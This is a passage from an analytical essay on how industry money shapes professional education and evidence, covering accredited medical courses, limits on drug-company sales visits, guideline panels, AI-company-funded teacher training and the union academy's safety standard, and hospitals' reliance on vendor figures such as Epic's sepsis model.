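ACCME, which accredits doctors' courses in the United States, adopted its current Standards for Integrity and Independence in 2020. The standards aim to keep sponsors from influencing a course's content, so that there is no such influence to disclose. Organisers must make every decision about content, teachers and spending. Companies that make or sell health products may give grants, but their employees generally may not plan or teach a course. Organisers must ask everyone who controls content about their ties to such companies, deal with any relevant conflict before the course starts, and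 tell the audience. They must also keep marketing separate from teaching. Much of what Parke-Davis did to promote gabapentin through courses would break these rules.

Industry still funds a lot of accredited continuing medical education. ACCME (2026) reports company grants separately from advertising and exhibition income. The percentages below are shares of organisers' total income, calculated from ACCME's figures.

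| Year | Company grants | Adverts and exhibits | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $694 million (28%) | $390 million (16%) | 44% |
| 2020 | $723 million (32%) | $220 million (10%) | 42% |
| 2025 | $842 million (22%) | $847 million (22%) | 44% |

The share of organisers' income that comes from industry grants, adverts and exhibits combined hasn't changed since 2015. The share from grants fell, but income from adverts and exhibits more than doubled. The estimate of 60% for 2006 probably counted both kinds of income, so most of the decline in industry's share happened before 2015, and well before the current standards.

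Exhibit income is less risky than grant income because a stand in a conference hall is openly an advertisement, and its buyer has no formal role in the lectures. But a medical society that depends on exhibitors still has a reason not to offend them, and societies earned $518 million from adverts and exhibits in 2025, compared with $64 million from grants.

Companies supported only 7% of courses and other activities in 2025, but these accounted for 22% of doctors' attendances. Supported activities drew about 273 doctors on average, compared with about 76 for unsupported ones. A rule covering this small share of activities therefore affects a good deal of what doctors hear. The difference in attendance doesn't prove that company money makes courses popular, since companies may prefer to fund large online programmes.

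Teachers' ties to industry remain the most common reason for ACCME to demand a follow-up report or put an organiser on probation. Only 1% of its 150 decisions in 2025 ended in probation or loss of accreditation, which could mean that most organisers obey the rules or that ACCME is lenient. It is also not known whether the rules made lectures less slanted, though repeating Bowman's count of what lecturers say would be an inexpensive way to find out. Organisers say they measured effects on patients' health in 12% of activities, but they used an objective measure in only about 2%, and these figures do not compare sponsored courses with others.

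Even perfect compliance would not remove the bias towards profitable topics that Van Harrison described. Suppose a university plans ten courses but can afford only four. A company that sells a new diabetes drug offers to pay for three more, all on diabetes. The university chooses the speakers, the company never sees the slides, and every lecture is fair. Doctors still get three extra courses on diabetes and none on back pain or alcohol. This breaks no rule, because the standards apply to each course separately and the bias is in which courses get funded.

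### Limits on sales visits

Between 2006 and 2012, some American teaching hospitals restricted visits by drug companies' sales representatives. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) used 16 million prescriptions in eight groups of drugs to compare 2,126 doctors at 19 of these hospitals with 24,593 similar doctors elsewhere.

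Promoted drugs had an average market share of 19.3% before the restrictions. Afterwards, their share fell by 1.67 percentage points more than among the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.18), about a twelfth of the original share. Drugs that companies weren't promoting gained 0.84 points.

Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven hospitals that limited gifts, restricted representatives' access to the building and set out how they would enforce the rules, but at only one of the eight hospitals that lacked at least one of these measures. If the fuller policies made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 50. However, hospitals chose their own policies, and doctors at those that chose to include enforcement may already have been turning away from brand-name drugs.

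None of the hospitals banned visits outright. The most common measure was a ban on meals and other small gifts, according to the university press release *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps' Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior* (Rea, 2017). Larkin took this as a sign that the gifts themselves influence doctors, which fits the evidence on free lunches, but acknowledged that the study couldn't definitively prove cause and effect.

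The researchers also had a possible secondary interest. The National Institute of Mental Health paid for the study, but the data came from CVS Caremark, which also employed two of the authors. The company manages drug benefits for insurers and employers, who save money when doctors prescribe cheaper drugs. The result should get the same scrutiny as a drug company's study, though this possible interest is no reason to reject it.

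Restrictions can also have drawbacks. *Barriers and facilitators* reports that places with such policies took up new medicines less and more slowly. This is harmful when the new drug is a real advance, though it is useful when the drug is an expensive copy of an old one. *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*, a review of research on sales visits, also mentions possible unintended consequences. Companies also sometimes pass on bad news about their drugs. UCLA Anderson Review cites a study in which word of a new drug's harmful side effects spread faster among doctors with industry ties.

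### Rules for guideline panels

In 2011 an Institute of Medicine committee set standards for clinical guidelines. It said that, where possible, no panel member should have a conflict of interest. If conflicts can't be avoided, the members who have them should be a minority, and none of them should chair the panel. Funders should have no part in writing the guidelines.

Organisations have often failed to follow disclosure and independence rules, even ones they had adopted themselves. Healthcare Value Hub notes that members of guideline committees and similar bodies have received hundreds of thousands of dollars from companies.

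A panel can follow the rule that most members have no conflicts and still be open to influence. On a panel of 15, seven members may have ties to a drug's maker, and they need to persuade only one of the other eight to win a vote. If the panel works by consensus, a few determined members can hold out until the wording suits them. Requiring a chair without conflicts may therefore do more good than requiring a majority without them, because the chair decides what the panel discusses and when discussion ends.

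Nobody has shown that disclosure and independence rules produce better guidelines. One surgeons' guideline made far fewer strong recommendations after its panel tightened its conflict-of-interest policy. That is encouraging, but it is a single example with no comparison group. Researchers could test the rules by giving the same evidence to two panels, one that meets the 2011 standards and one that doesn't, and comparing their recommendations.

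Strict rules also shrink the pool of experts, particularly for rare diseases, where almost everyone who has run a trial has worked with a manufacturer. Panels can still invite these experts to give evidence and answer questions without letting them vote.

### Independent educators

Limits on drug companies leave open who else will inform doctors about drugs. Jerry Avorn and Stephen Soumerai proposed copying the companies' most effective method, the office visit. In their version, now called academic detailing, a pharmacist or other trained educator with no ties to a manufacturer visits doctors, asks what they prescribe and why, and discusses the evidence with them.

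Avorn and Soumerai published a randomised trial of the idea in 1983, involving 435 doctors who were prescribing drugs that the researchers thought overused. Some received printed material, and others also received visits from pharmacists. The visits reduced prescribing of those drugs by 14% compared with a control group, while printed material alone had no significant effect. *Strategies To Increase Alcohol Screening in Health Care Settings* describes a trial of the same size, probably this one, and reports that doctors who received more visits changed more.

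Random assignment solves the selection problem that weakens most research on drug companies, because the doctors who got visits were no keener on the message beforehand than the rest. Later trials support the result. *Paying Physicians to Prescribe Generic Drugs and Follow-On Biologics* cites a combined analysis of 28 studies as evidence for the visits. In trials of this kind, the share of cases in which professionals follow the recommended practice typically rises by five or six percentage points.

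The method works for much the same reasons as sales visits. Educators tailor the conversation to what a particular doctor knows and believes, as *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* explains, and they save time for doctors who can't read everything. Researchers published 188 new clinical guidelines in 2022 alone. But the method is equally persuasive when the message is wrong, so its value depends on who prepares the message. Insurers and governments often pay for advice on prescribing. They gain when doctors choose cheaper drugs, and may also gain when doctors prescribe nothing, so a careful reader should check their advice for neglected benefits, just as one checks a company's for neglected harms.

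A 2003 Italian law requires drug companies to give the national medicines agency 5% of their promotional spending, excluding staff costs. Part of the money funds independent research, including drug comparisons that no manufacturer has a reason to run. The agency chooses the projects, so the companies have no influence over the topics. Excluding staff costs weakens the levy, however, because the main cost of a sales visit is the representative's salary.

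American states did something similar with money from the gabapentin settlement, using it to fund grants for educating doctors and patients about drugs. Steinman, who had analysed Parke-Davis's internal documents, worked on one of these projects. In *Suicide-related behaviors in older patients with new anti-epileptic drug use*, Steinman declared this grant and unpaid work as an expert witness against Pfizer. Settlement money is harder to plan around than a levy because it arrives only after a company has been caught, and it runs out.

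### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they improve advice or prescribing, from strongest to weakest.

| Remedy | Best test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by independent educators | Randomised trials with practising doctors | Modest improvement in prescribing |
| Limits on sales visits and gifts | Large comparison with matched doctors | Promoted drugs lost about a twelfth of their market share |
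| Public registers of payments | Comparisons between states and professions | From no clear effect to a fall of a few per cent |
| Telling the audience about a conflict | Randomised experiments, mostly artificial | Mixed, and sometimes more biased advice |
| Rules for guideline panels | Two editions of one guideline | Fewer strong recommendations, cause unclear |
| Separating course money from content | No direct test of the current rules | Unknown |
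| Levies and settlement grants | No direct test of their effect on prescribing | Unknown |

This ranking has the same weakness as the sepsis panel's grades, which put Xigris above antibiotics because somebody had paid for a large trial of it. It favors measures that are easy to test in randomized trials, such as educators' visits, over national rules, which are hard to test that way. Separation may be more valuable than its rank suggests, since it removes the most direct way for a sponsor to shape a course. Graham and colleagues (2025) call for more evaluation of policies other than disclosure, which would help to rank the measures in the lower half of the table.

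Restricting sales visits and providing independent education work well together. In an editorial on the hospital study, quoted in Psychiatric News (2017), Colette DeJong and Adams Dudley warned that limiting contact with companies has risks if nobody replaces the education about new drugs that the companies provide. A hospital that turns sales representatives away could bring in independent educators instead.

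## Teacher training paid for by AI companies

In a national survey in autumn 2024, 58% of American teachers had received no training on generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images, according to Banerji (2024) in *What OpenAI's PD for Teachers Does—and Doesn't—Do*. A RAND study cited by K-12 Dive found that 67% of low-poverty school districts offered teachers AI training in 2024, compared with 39% of high-poverty ones. Training has spread since, but nearly 70% of teachers in a 2026 survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation still had no guidance on using AI for one-to-one teaching, as Buyinza (2026) notes in *In the AI Revolution, Who Gets to Lead the Nation's Classrooms?*.

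AI companies have filled part of this gap, with varying control over what teachers are taught. In September 2026 Google's charitable arm committed $4 million to the non-profit Digital Promise to spread Google's own course series for teachers, as Johnson (2026) announced in *Expanding free AI training for educators*. OpenAI has produced a course with a children's media charity. It also pays, together with Microsoft and Anthropic, for a training academy that a teachers' union runs.

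### OpenAI's one-hour course

In November 2024 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates films, apps and websites for children, released a free online course on ChatGPT. Its three parts cover what AI is, how teachers can use it and what the risks are. OpenAI described the course as an hour long, but Banerji finished it in about 30 minutes.

Most of OpenAI's course teaches prompting, or how to word a request to a chatbot. It compares an "OK" prompt with a better one and supplies a library of ready-made prompts for tasks like drafting emails and writing quizzes. It spends much less time on risks. Eric Curts, who coaches school districts in Ohio on AI, spends one hour of his three-hour sessions on them. A third of OpenAI's course would be 20 minutes, or 10 at Banerji's pace. The section on harms also leaves out plagiarism and deepfakes.

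Curts still called the course a good introduction and liked its repeated warnings not to enter information that identifies pupils. Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Harvard's metaLAB, was much more critical in *How Does OpenAI Imagine K-12 Education?*, a post in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, but he found the prompting advice helpful and credited the course with saying plainly that ChatGPT can be inaccurate. The operating instructions were the best part, which isn't surprising because OpenAI knows how its own tool works.

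The reviewers criticized the course more for what it left out. Curts said it lacked common classroom tasks, such as rewriting a text for weaker readers or adapting work for pupils with disabilities. Pat Yongpradit of Code.org, a non-profit that promotes computer science in schools, said the course spent one sentence on how AI works and never connected this to AI's limits. He also wanted examples of tasks for which bias makes AI unsuitable. The course contained one such example, apparently unintentionally. In a demonstration Salvaggio describes, ChatGPT illustrates a lesson on the Mexican Revolution. The men all have giant moustaches, the women look identical and the child soldiers are all white, but the course doesn't comment on this.

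Salvaggio's strongest objection is about time. The course invites teachers to imagine halving the time they spend on lesson planning, but gives no evidence that they would. It also tells them to keep refining their prompts and to verify every statement before sharing it. This is sound advice, but following it takes time, and teachers have to work out the net saving themselves, like the hospital office that was told it would save 10 minutes a letter.

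About 10,000 educators took the course in its first two weeks. Common Sense Media told Banerji that 98% of teachers said it had given them new ideas or strategies they could apply to their work. This measures satisfaction, and a teacher could truthfully agree but never use the ideas, or use them and find that pupils learned less. Surveys of sponsored medical courses had the same limitation.

A free one-hour introduction doesn't need rigorous testing, and OpenAI said it deliberately kept the course short and simple. Districts can also create their own training. The Agua Fria district in Arizona has run a monthly group of teachers, librarians and administrators since 2022, and its members train colleagues every quarter. But Drew Olssen, who coordinates technology there, said many districts lack the time and money to do this, and he thought free courses like OpenAI's were a good place to start.

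### What the three companies gave the union

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the country's second-largest teachers' union, announced its National Academy for AI Instruction in July 2025. The academy is based in Manhattan and offers free training to all 1.8 million AFT members. It aims to reach 400,000 educators in five years.

OpenAI's contribution to the academy is $10 million, according to the CBS News report on the academy's launch. *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (Gecker, 2025) lists it as $8 million in funding and $2 million in technical resources. OpenAI's *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025) also counts engineering help and computing access as part of the $10 million. Gecker gives no period for Anthropic's $500,000, but a union spokesman told CBS News that it covered the first year. Together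 with Microsoft's contribution, these sums add up to the $23 million that the union announced.

| Company | Announced gift | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $12.5 million over five years | 54% |
| OpenAI | $10 million over five years, including $2 million in kind | 43% |
| Anthropic | $500,000 for the first year | 2% |

The academy's $23 million comes to $57.50 for each of the 400,000 teachers it aims to train, which would not buy much classroom time. Workshops in San Antonio in September 2025 and New York in March 2026 each drew about 50 people. At that size, the academy would need 8,000 sessions to reach its target, or more than four a day for five years, so most of those teachers will have to learn online. Nearly every description of the academy includes the 400,000 figure, which is a goal rather than a count of people trained.

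### Who decides what the academy teaches

The National Academy for AI Instruction's website promises that the AFT "retains full control over content and messaging". According to Gecker, the union required that educators design and lead the training, that sessions include tools from several companies, and that the union own the materials. John Holleran, who teaches at the academy, said the companies take no part in developing courses, although their representatives sometimes visit to answer questions and hear what teachers think. Education Week (2026) reported that in May 2026 the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, said the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum.

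All these assurances come from the union, which would be embarrassed if they were untrue. There are signs of some company involvement. In an August 2025 article in EdTech Magazine (2025) about what the academy was building, a manager at Microsoft Elevate, the company's training programme, said "we're developing" a course track for teachers. It isn't clear whether "we" meant Microsoft or the partnership. *Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses* (Sparks, 2026) describes the academy's trainers as teachers who have "limited support from developers".

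Companies can also affect what teachers learn without writing lessons. *National Academy for AI Instruction*, a page on Share My Lesson, the union's site for teaching materials, offers tools and "learning paths" from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic alongside the union's own webinars and policy guides. OpenAI's gift includes priority access to its technology, credits for building classroom tools on its models, and help connecting AI tools to the academy's learning platform. Free credits for one company's models give instructors a good reason to use those models in their demonstrations.

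The workshops are practical and use rival products. In San Antonio, teachers produced lesson plans with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and two tools made for schools. The trainer told them that "AI, like it or not, is part of our world". In New York, teachers built agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. One agent checked lessons for gaps and confusing wording, and others drafted letters to parents that followed district and union rules. Using several brands reduces the risk that the academy will favor one, but all the funders gain if teachers use AI more.

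Teachers seem to leave this training with reservations about AI. Shen (2026) found that teachers at a May 2026 workshop saw promise in AI for planning lessons but feared it would weaken pupils' thinking. Weingarten has observed that people become less afraid of AI as they use it more. This could be because experience corrects groundless fears or because familiarity makes people less careful, and a developer would benefit in either case.

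The union argues that it had few alternatives to taking the money. "There is no one else who is helping us with this," Weingarten told Gecker, adding that the union had approached the companies. The AFT's *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025) describes the partnerships as a "strategic necessity, not blind trust" and says the union endorses no company. The larger National Education Association made a similar choice, taking $325,000 from Microsoft to develop online courses, on terms like the AFT's. Meanwhile, the federal government was encouraging companies to pay for AI education, and more than 100 had signed up.

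Weingarten compares the academy to the centres where unions train carpenters and electricians with help from industry, according to Route Fifty's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech's bottom line?* (2025). The comparison only partly fits. Building firms pay to train carpenters because they want to hire good ones, but Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are more like a drill manufacturer funding a carpentry course, because they sell to the schools that employ the teachers.

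The best evidence of the union's independence is its behaviour since it accepted the money. In May 2026, Weingarten's *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on* (2026) set out a plan for schools that included banning AI tools for elementary school pupils. In July, delegates to the union's convention voted to limit pupils' use of AI and to campaign for a tax on AI developers (Sparks, 2026, *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities*). However, these limits mostly concern pupils, while the academy promotes AI skills among teachers, where the companies' interests and the union's are closer. The union also has a secondary interest in protecting its members' jobs, which may make it readier to believe that AI will help teachers and not replace them.

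### The safety and privacy standard

The union also wanted the companies to accept legal obligations. In September 2026 the National Academy for AI Instruction and Microsoft signed the academy's 31-page agreement, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026). OpenAI was still negotiating that month, and Anthropic signed its own version in November. Weingarten had said that the companies were quicker to leave the curriculum alone than to accept the standard, because the standard would force them to change their products.

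The standard has ten principles, most of them about data. A company may not sell information from pupils or teachers, or train its models on it except for narrow safety purposes. Districts control how long the company keeps data, and the company must tell them about a suspected breach within 72 hours. The company must let districts switch products off by age, grade or use, and may not offer pupils chatbots designed to foster emotional attachment. It must also publish guides for families and plain-language explanations of how its products work and fail.

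The academy also agreed to teach that educators cannot let AI grade work without human review, decide on discipline or placement, or assess anyone's emotions. A year earlier, Gecker had described teachers in San Antonio marvelling as AI graded classwork instantly. The requirement gives trainers more reason than a seller would have to explain the limits of that demonstration.

The protections have several gaps. They cover only products designed and marketed mainly for education, so a teacher who uses a general office assistant may fall outside them. A company can leave the agreement on 60 days' notice, although its promises not to sell data or train on it are permanent. It may also use data stripped of identifying details to improve its products. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reports that studies show AI models can often identify people in such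 data by combining scattered clues, though nobody has tested this on pupils' data.

A district can enforce Microsoft's protections only if it writes them into its own contract (Fortune, 2026). It can then end the contract or seek damages if Microsoft breaks the terms. By December, about two dozen districts had expressed interest, a Microsoft executive told Keierleber for *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*. The United States has roughly 13,000 school districts. Anthropic's version may require less work from schools. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) wrote in *美國教師聯盟與 Anthropic 簽約 為校園 AI 設資安與透明標準* that it applies automatically to Claude for Teachers, Anthropic's product for schoolteachers, and to existing district contracts.

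Binding terms are useful because voluntary assurances can be wrong even when a company means well. In July 2026 Anthropic pledged to align Claude for Teachers with the federal law on pupils' records. In August it clarified that teachers might still break that law by uploading pupils' work without their district's approval. Anthropic corrected the guidance quickly, but a teacher who had read only the July version could have uploaded a class's essays in good faith.

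The academy can remove a company that seriously breaches the standard and fails to repair the breach. But Microsoft supplies more than half of the academy's announced funding, which gives the academy a conflict of interest in enforcing the standard. Districts' own contracts are the stronger safeguard because districts do not depend on that money.

### Evidence that pupils learn

None of the ten principles requires a company to show that pupils learn more with its product. The closest requirement is that each company fund, within 12 months, a study of how AI products perform for different groups of pupils. The academy or an independent university chooses the researchers, and the company can't edit, delay or suppress the results. Few of the sponsored medical courses and guidelines had such strong protection from their funders. But the study concerns fairness and accessibility, so a product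 could pass even if no group learned much from it.

A privacy agreement doesn't have to establish whether a product works, but the document is described in its own text as "a seal of excellence", which a busy head teacher could easily take as a general recommendation.

Schools have good reason to want independent evidence on learning. *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared studies of school programmes in the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government register that screens education research for quality. Here "developer" means the maker of any school programme, not only of AI. Studies that developers had carried out or commissioned found an average effect of about 0.31 standard deviations, compared with about 0.17 in independent studies. An effect of 0.17 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about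 the 57th, while an effect of 0.31 would move the same pupil to about the 62nd.

Wolf and colleagues found evidence against the explanation that developers commission studies of better programmes. The studies had also met the register's standards, so crude errors probably do not explain the whole gap. A developer can get a flattering average from sound studies by publishing only the successes. Most of these programmes predate generative AI, so the gap for AI products could be larger or smaller.

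Sellers' summaries of other people's research also need checking. In its announcement of the academy, OpenAI wrote that 6 in 10 educators were already using an AI tool and reported saving an average of six hours a week. The six-hour figure came from a Gallup survey, but it was the teachers' own estimate and covered only those who used AI at least weekly, about 3 in 10. A school that assumed 60% of its staff would each save six hours would expect about twice the saving that the survey supports.

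Independent evidence on AI products is slow to collect. A trial that follows pupils for a school year may end after the developer has replaced the model it tested. This makes it hard for honest companies to provide current evidence, and other companies can use the delay as an excuse for not providing it.

### Parents, school districts and Google

Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother who campaigns for a moratorium on AI in New York City's schools, called the standard "a giant nothingburger" because it doesn't deal with AI's effects on learning and pupils' well-being. The standard doesn't address the effects on learning, but it does address some risks to well-being by banning companion-style features and requiring companies to evaluate safeguards for topics such as self-harm. Josh Golin, who heads the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Common Dreams that the agreement puts an unfair burden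 on schools. He wants industry-wide laws that state attorneys general and private citizens can enforce. Weingarten also wants legislation and presents the standard as a substitute until it passes.

In early September 2026, days before Microsoft and the union presented their standard, the two largest school districts announced limits on pupils' use of AI tools. New York City's one-year moratorium covers elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles's restrictions cover pupils of all ages. Michael Mulgrew, president of the union's New York affiliate, supported both the standard and the city's moratorium. He wants teachers who already have AI training to examine the products before the city considers lifting the moratorium. If they do, some of the people judging Microsoft's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's products will have learned about AI in courses those companies funded.

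Google, the leading supplier of education technology to American schools, has not joined the academy's funders but is in a separate dispute over AI in its search engine. Keierleber reports that officials in Los Angeles disabled the AI summaries in Google's search results on school devices. Google has said that districts that opt out of its AI features will lose access to its search engine. In December, 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate. A district that has weighed the advice and decided against AI may reverse its decision if it would otherwise lose the search engine. The union's standard would not necessarily prevent this even if Google signed, because its definition of educational products excludes general-purpose search.

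## Hospitals relying on AI vendors' documents

Medical software usually comes with more evidence than schools get about a chatbot, because the developer has tested it on patients' records and can state how accurate it was. But a hospital that doesn't run its own test has to trust the developer's figure. The best-known figure that did not hold up concerns sepsis, the condition Lilly sold Xigris to treat.

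### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems makes the patient record software that many American hospitals use. It had 42% of the acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. In 2018 Epic released a model that uses patients' records to score their risk of sepsis, so that staff can start treatment sooner. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

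Epic's documents gave the model an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a model that always ranked such pairs correctly would have an AUC of 1.

*External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic's figures implied an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

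An AUC doesn't show how many alerts staff will have to deal with, because that depends on the alert threshold the hospital chooses. At the threshold used in the Michigan study, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, 6,128 of them without sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
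| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 cases, or 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, about 8.3 for each case caught. Picking the same number of hospitalisations at random would have caught about 463 cases, so the scores were somewhat informative. But doctors were already treating most of the patients the model caught. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

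Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, which is an innocent explanation for part of the gap between their figures. Epic used billing codes, which hospital staff assign so that the hospital can be paid, while the researchers looked for clinical signs in the record. A patient whose sepsis nobody wrote down would count as a case in the Michigan study but not in Epic's test. The cases doctors write down are probably also more obvious, so a model should find them more easily. Both figures could therefore be correct, but a hospital that buys a warning system mainly wants to find the patients its doctors would miss.

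The first model's inputs may also have contributed to the discrepancy. They included antibiotic orders, which doctors usually place when they already suspect an infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, give this as a possible reason, along with the choice of definition and the model's limited ability to work at new hospitals.

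The problem extended beyond sepsis. Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, pooled 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. TechTarget gives the average AUCs as 0.79 for predicting that a patient will deteriorate, 0.76 for end-of-life care, 0.70 for unplanned readmission, 0.65 for sepsis and 0.62 for missed appointments. These averages were consistently lower than Epic's own figures, and for the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life tools they fell below the lower end of Epic's reported confidence intervals.

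The errors here have an ordinary statistical cause, even though they all favor the product, which is the pattern the Office of Research Integrity tells investigators to look for. A model nearly always does best on patients like those it learned from, so a developer who tests honestly on familiar data will still tend to report a figure that is too high for other patients. Averages also hide wide variation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first sepsis model with AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

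### What Epic changed

Epic replied to the Northwell study that most of the tests covered its first-generation models, and that it already advises customers to customise its tools and validate them on their own cases. The first point is fair, because Epic released a second sepsis model in November 2022, which each hospital can train on its own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this model predicts sepsis as defined by clinical criteria rather than billing codes.

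Wong and colleagues tested the second model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, using scores it produced during routine care. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the result was consistent with the developer's figure. The first model, running in the background at the same hospitals, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84.

To compare the hospitals, the researchers set the alarm at each one to catch 60% of cases.

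| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

If Michigan had copied Emory's setting of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. The table also shows why AUC alone is a poor guide for a buyer. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but its flagged patients were less likely to have sepsis than Oregon's because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth.

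Epic usefully warns that scores from a patient's first hour are unreliable if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases there. Many of the excluded patients may have been so ill on arrival that no alert was needed, but a hospital that expected the model to find 60% of its sepsis patients would be disappointed.

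All four systems in the study had tuned the model to their own patients, so the results don't show how it performs without that tuning. The researchers also did not test whether the alerts saved lives. Their source for Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86 is a Microsoft Teams call with two Epic employees, which a hospital manager can't look up.

Many hospitals had not moved to the better model. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Good results for version 2 do not apply to hospitals running version 1, but their managers could easily read them as reassurance about "the Epic sepsis model".

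### OpenAI's prompts for clinicians

Epic's model does one thing, which makes it possible to test. A general chatbot can help with almost any part of a doctor's work, and its developer's guidance influences which parts doctors try. OpenAI's *Healthcare* (2026), a page on the company's training site, offers prompts for ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for hospitals. It covers nine tasks:

- choosing diagnostic tests
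- working through possible diagnoses
- drawing up a plan of care
- writing the clinical note
- counselling the patient
- handing care over to others
- checking care against guidelines
- looking up clinical references
- applying the hospital's own protocols

Each task has a worked example and a fill-in-the-blank template. Some of the templates are well designed. One prompts ChatGPT for the findings that would count for or against each diagnosis, which the doctor can check against the patient. Another prompts it for what should trigger a change to more or less intensive care. The prompts for local protocols request a link to the relevant section, and OpenAI describes the product as giving cited answers from medical sources, so a doctor can follow the link and read the original.

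The page gives no error rates, though, and it has no instructions for clinicians to check the output or to avoid using the tool for certain tasks. It covers choosing tests and planning treatment, where a mistake can injure someone, in the same way as discharge paperwork.

One example prompt describes a 28-year-old woman with pain in one knee, a tight calf and a sore chest wall after a long journey. It asks for a ranked list of possible diagnoses, then asks how to tell a common knee complaint from muscle strain, inflamed rib cartilage and stress, all four of which are fairly harmless. Calf and chest symptoms after prolonged travel can also be signs of a potentially fatal blood clot that has moved from the leg to the lungs. A good model would probably list a clot, but the wording of the question points away from it, and nothing on the page alerts the reader to this.

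In the other example, a paediatrician gives ChatGPT a child's age, sex and three symptoms, and asks for a full note with history, examination, assessment and plan, formatted as it would appear in a real chart. The prompt contains no examination findings, so the model should leave blanks for the doctor to fill. If it invents a breathing rate instead, a tired doctor might sign the note without noticing.

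OpenAI has published much of the missing information elsewhere. *HealthBench* (Arora et al., 2025) tested the company's models on 5,000 health conversations, using scoring criteria written by 262 doctors. The best model tested earned 60% of the available points, and an older one 32%. These are not error rates for the nine tasks, but they show that the models made mistakes. The company also worked with Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, on a study of 39,849 patient visits. Clinicians who had an AI tool to review their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, although the difference in how patients felt afterwards was not statistically significant. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

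One page isn't enough to show that OpenAI hides its products' limits. But a doctor with five minutes is much more likely to read the prompts than a benchmark paper, and one sentence with a link would have connected the two. In the Penda study, the tool reviewed decisions that clinicians had already made, while most of OpenAI's prompts ask for a first draft of the decision, so the favourable result from Nairobi may not apply to that use.

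In 2025, Google was more cautious when it released MedGemma, a medical model that other companies can build on. Its model card stated that the outputs were not meant to directly inform diagnosis or treatment and needed independent verification. The comparison is imperfect because Google was addressing developers who would build their own products, and the warning also protects Google from blame. A blanket warning also doesn't help a doctor decide which answers to check first.

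### The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI

Hospitals can also use guidance from bodies that don't sell AI. In 2025 the Joint Commission, the hospital accreditor whose pain education Purdue had helped to fund, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with the Coalition for Health AI. The coalition is a non-profit whose nearly 3,000 member organisations include hospital systems and universities such as the Mayo Clinic, Duke and Stanford, but also Google and Microsoft, which sell AI to hospitals. This arrangement is closest to the sleep council with mattress makers among its members, which falls between a seller's own manual and independent advice.

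Much of the advice is what an independent adviser would give. Before buying, hospitals should ask developers how they tested the tool for its intended use, what risks and limits they know of, and how they looked for bias and in which groups of patients. Hospitals should also ask whether the developer will tune or test the tool on a sample that resembles their own patients. A hospital that had asked Epic these questions in 2018 might have learned about the billing codes.

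Under the guidance, hospitals share responsibility with the developer. They should test tools regularly, check for bias in their own data, and watch for changes after updates. They should check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than those that handle paperwork, and settle in the contract who does the monitoring. Staff should report harm and near misses, and the hospital should pass these reports on confidentially to an independent organisation that can spot patterns.

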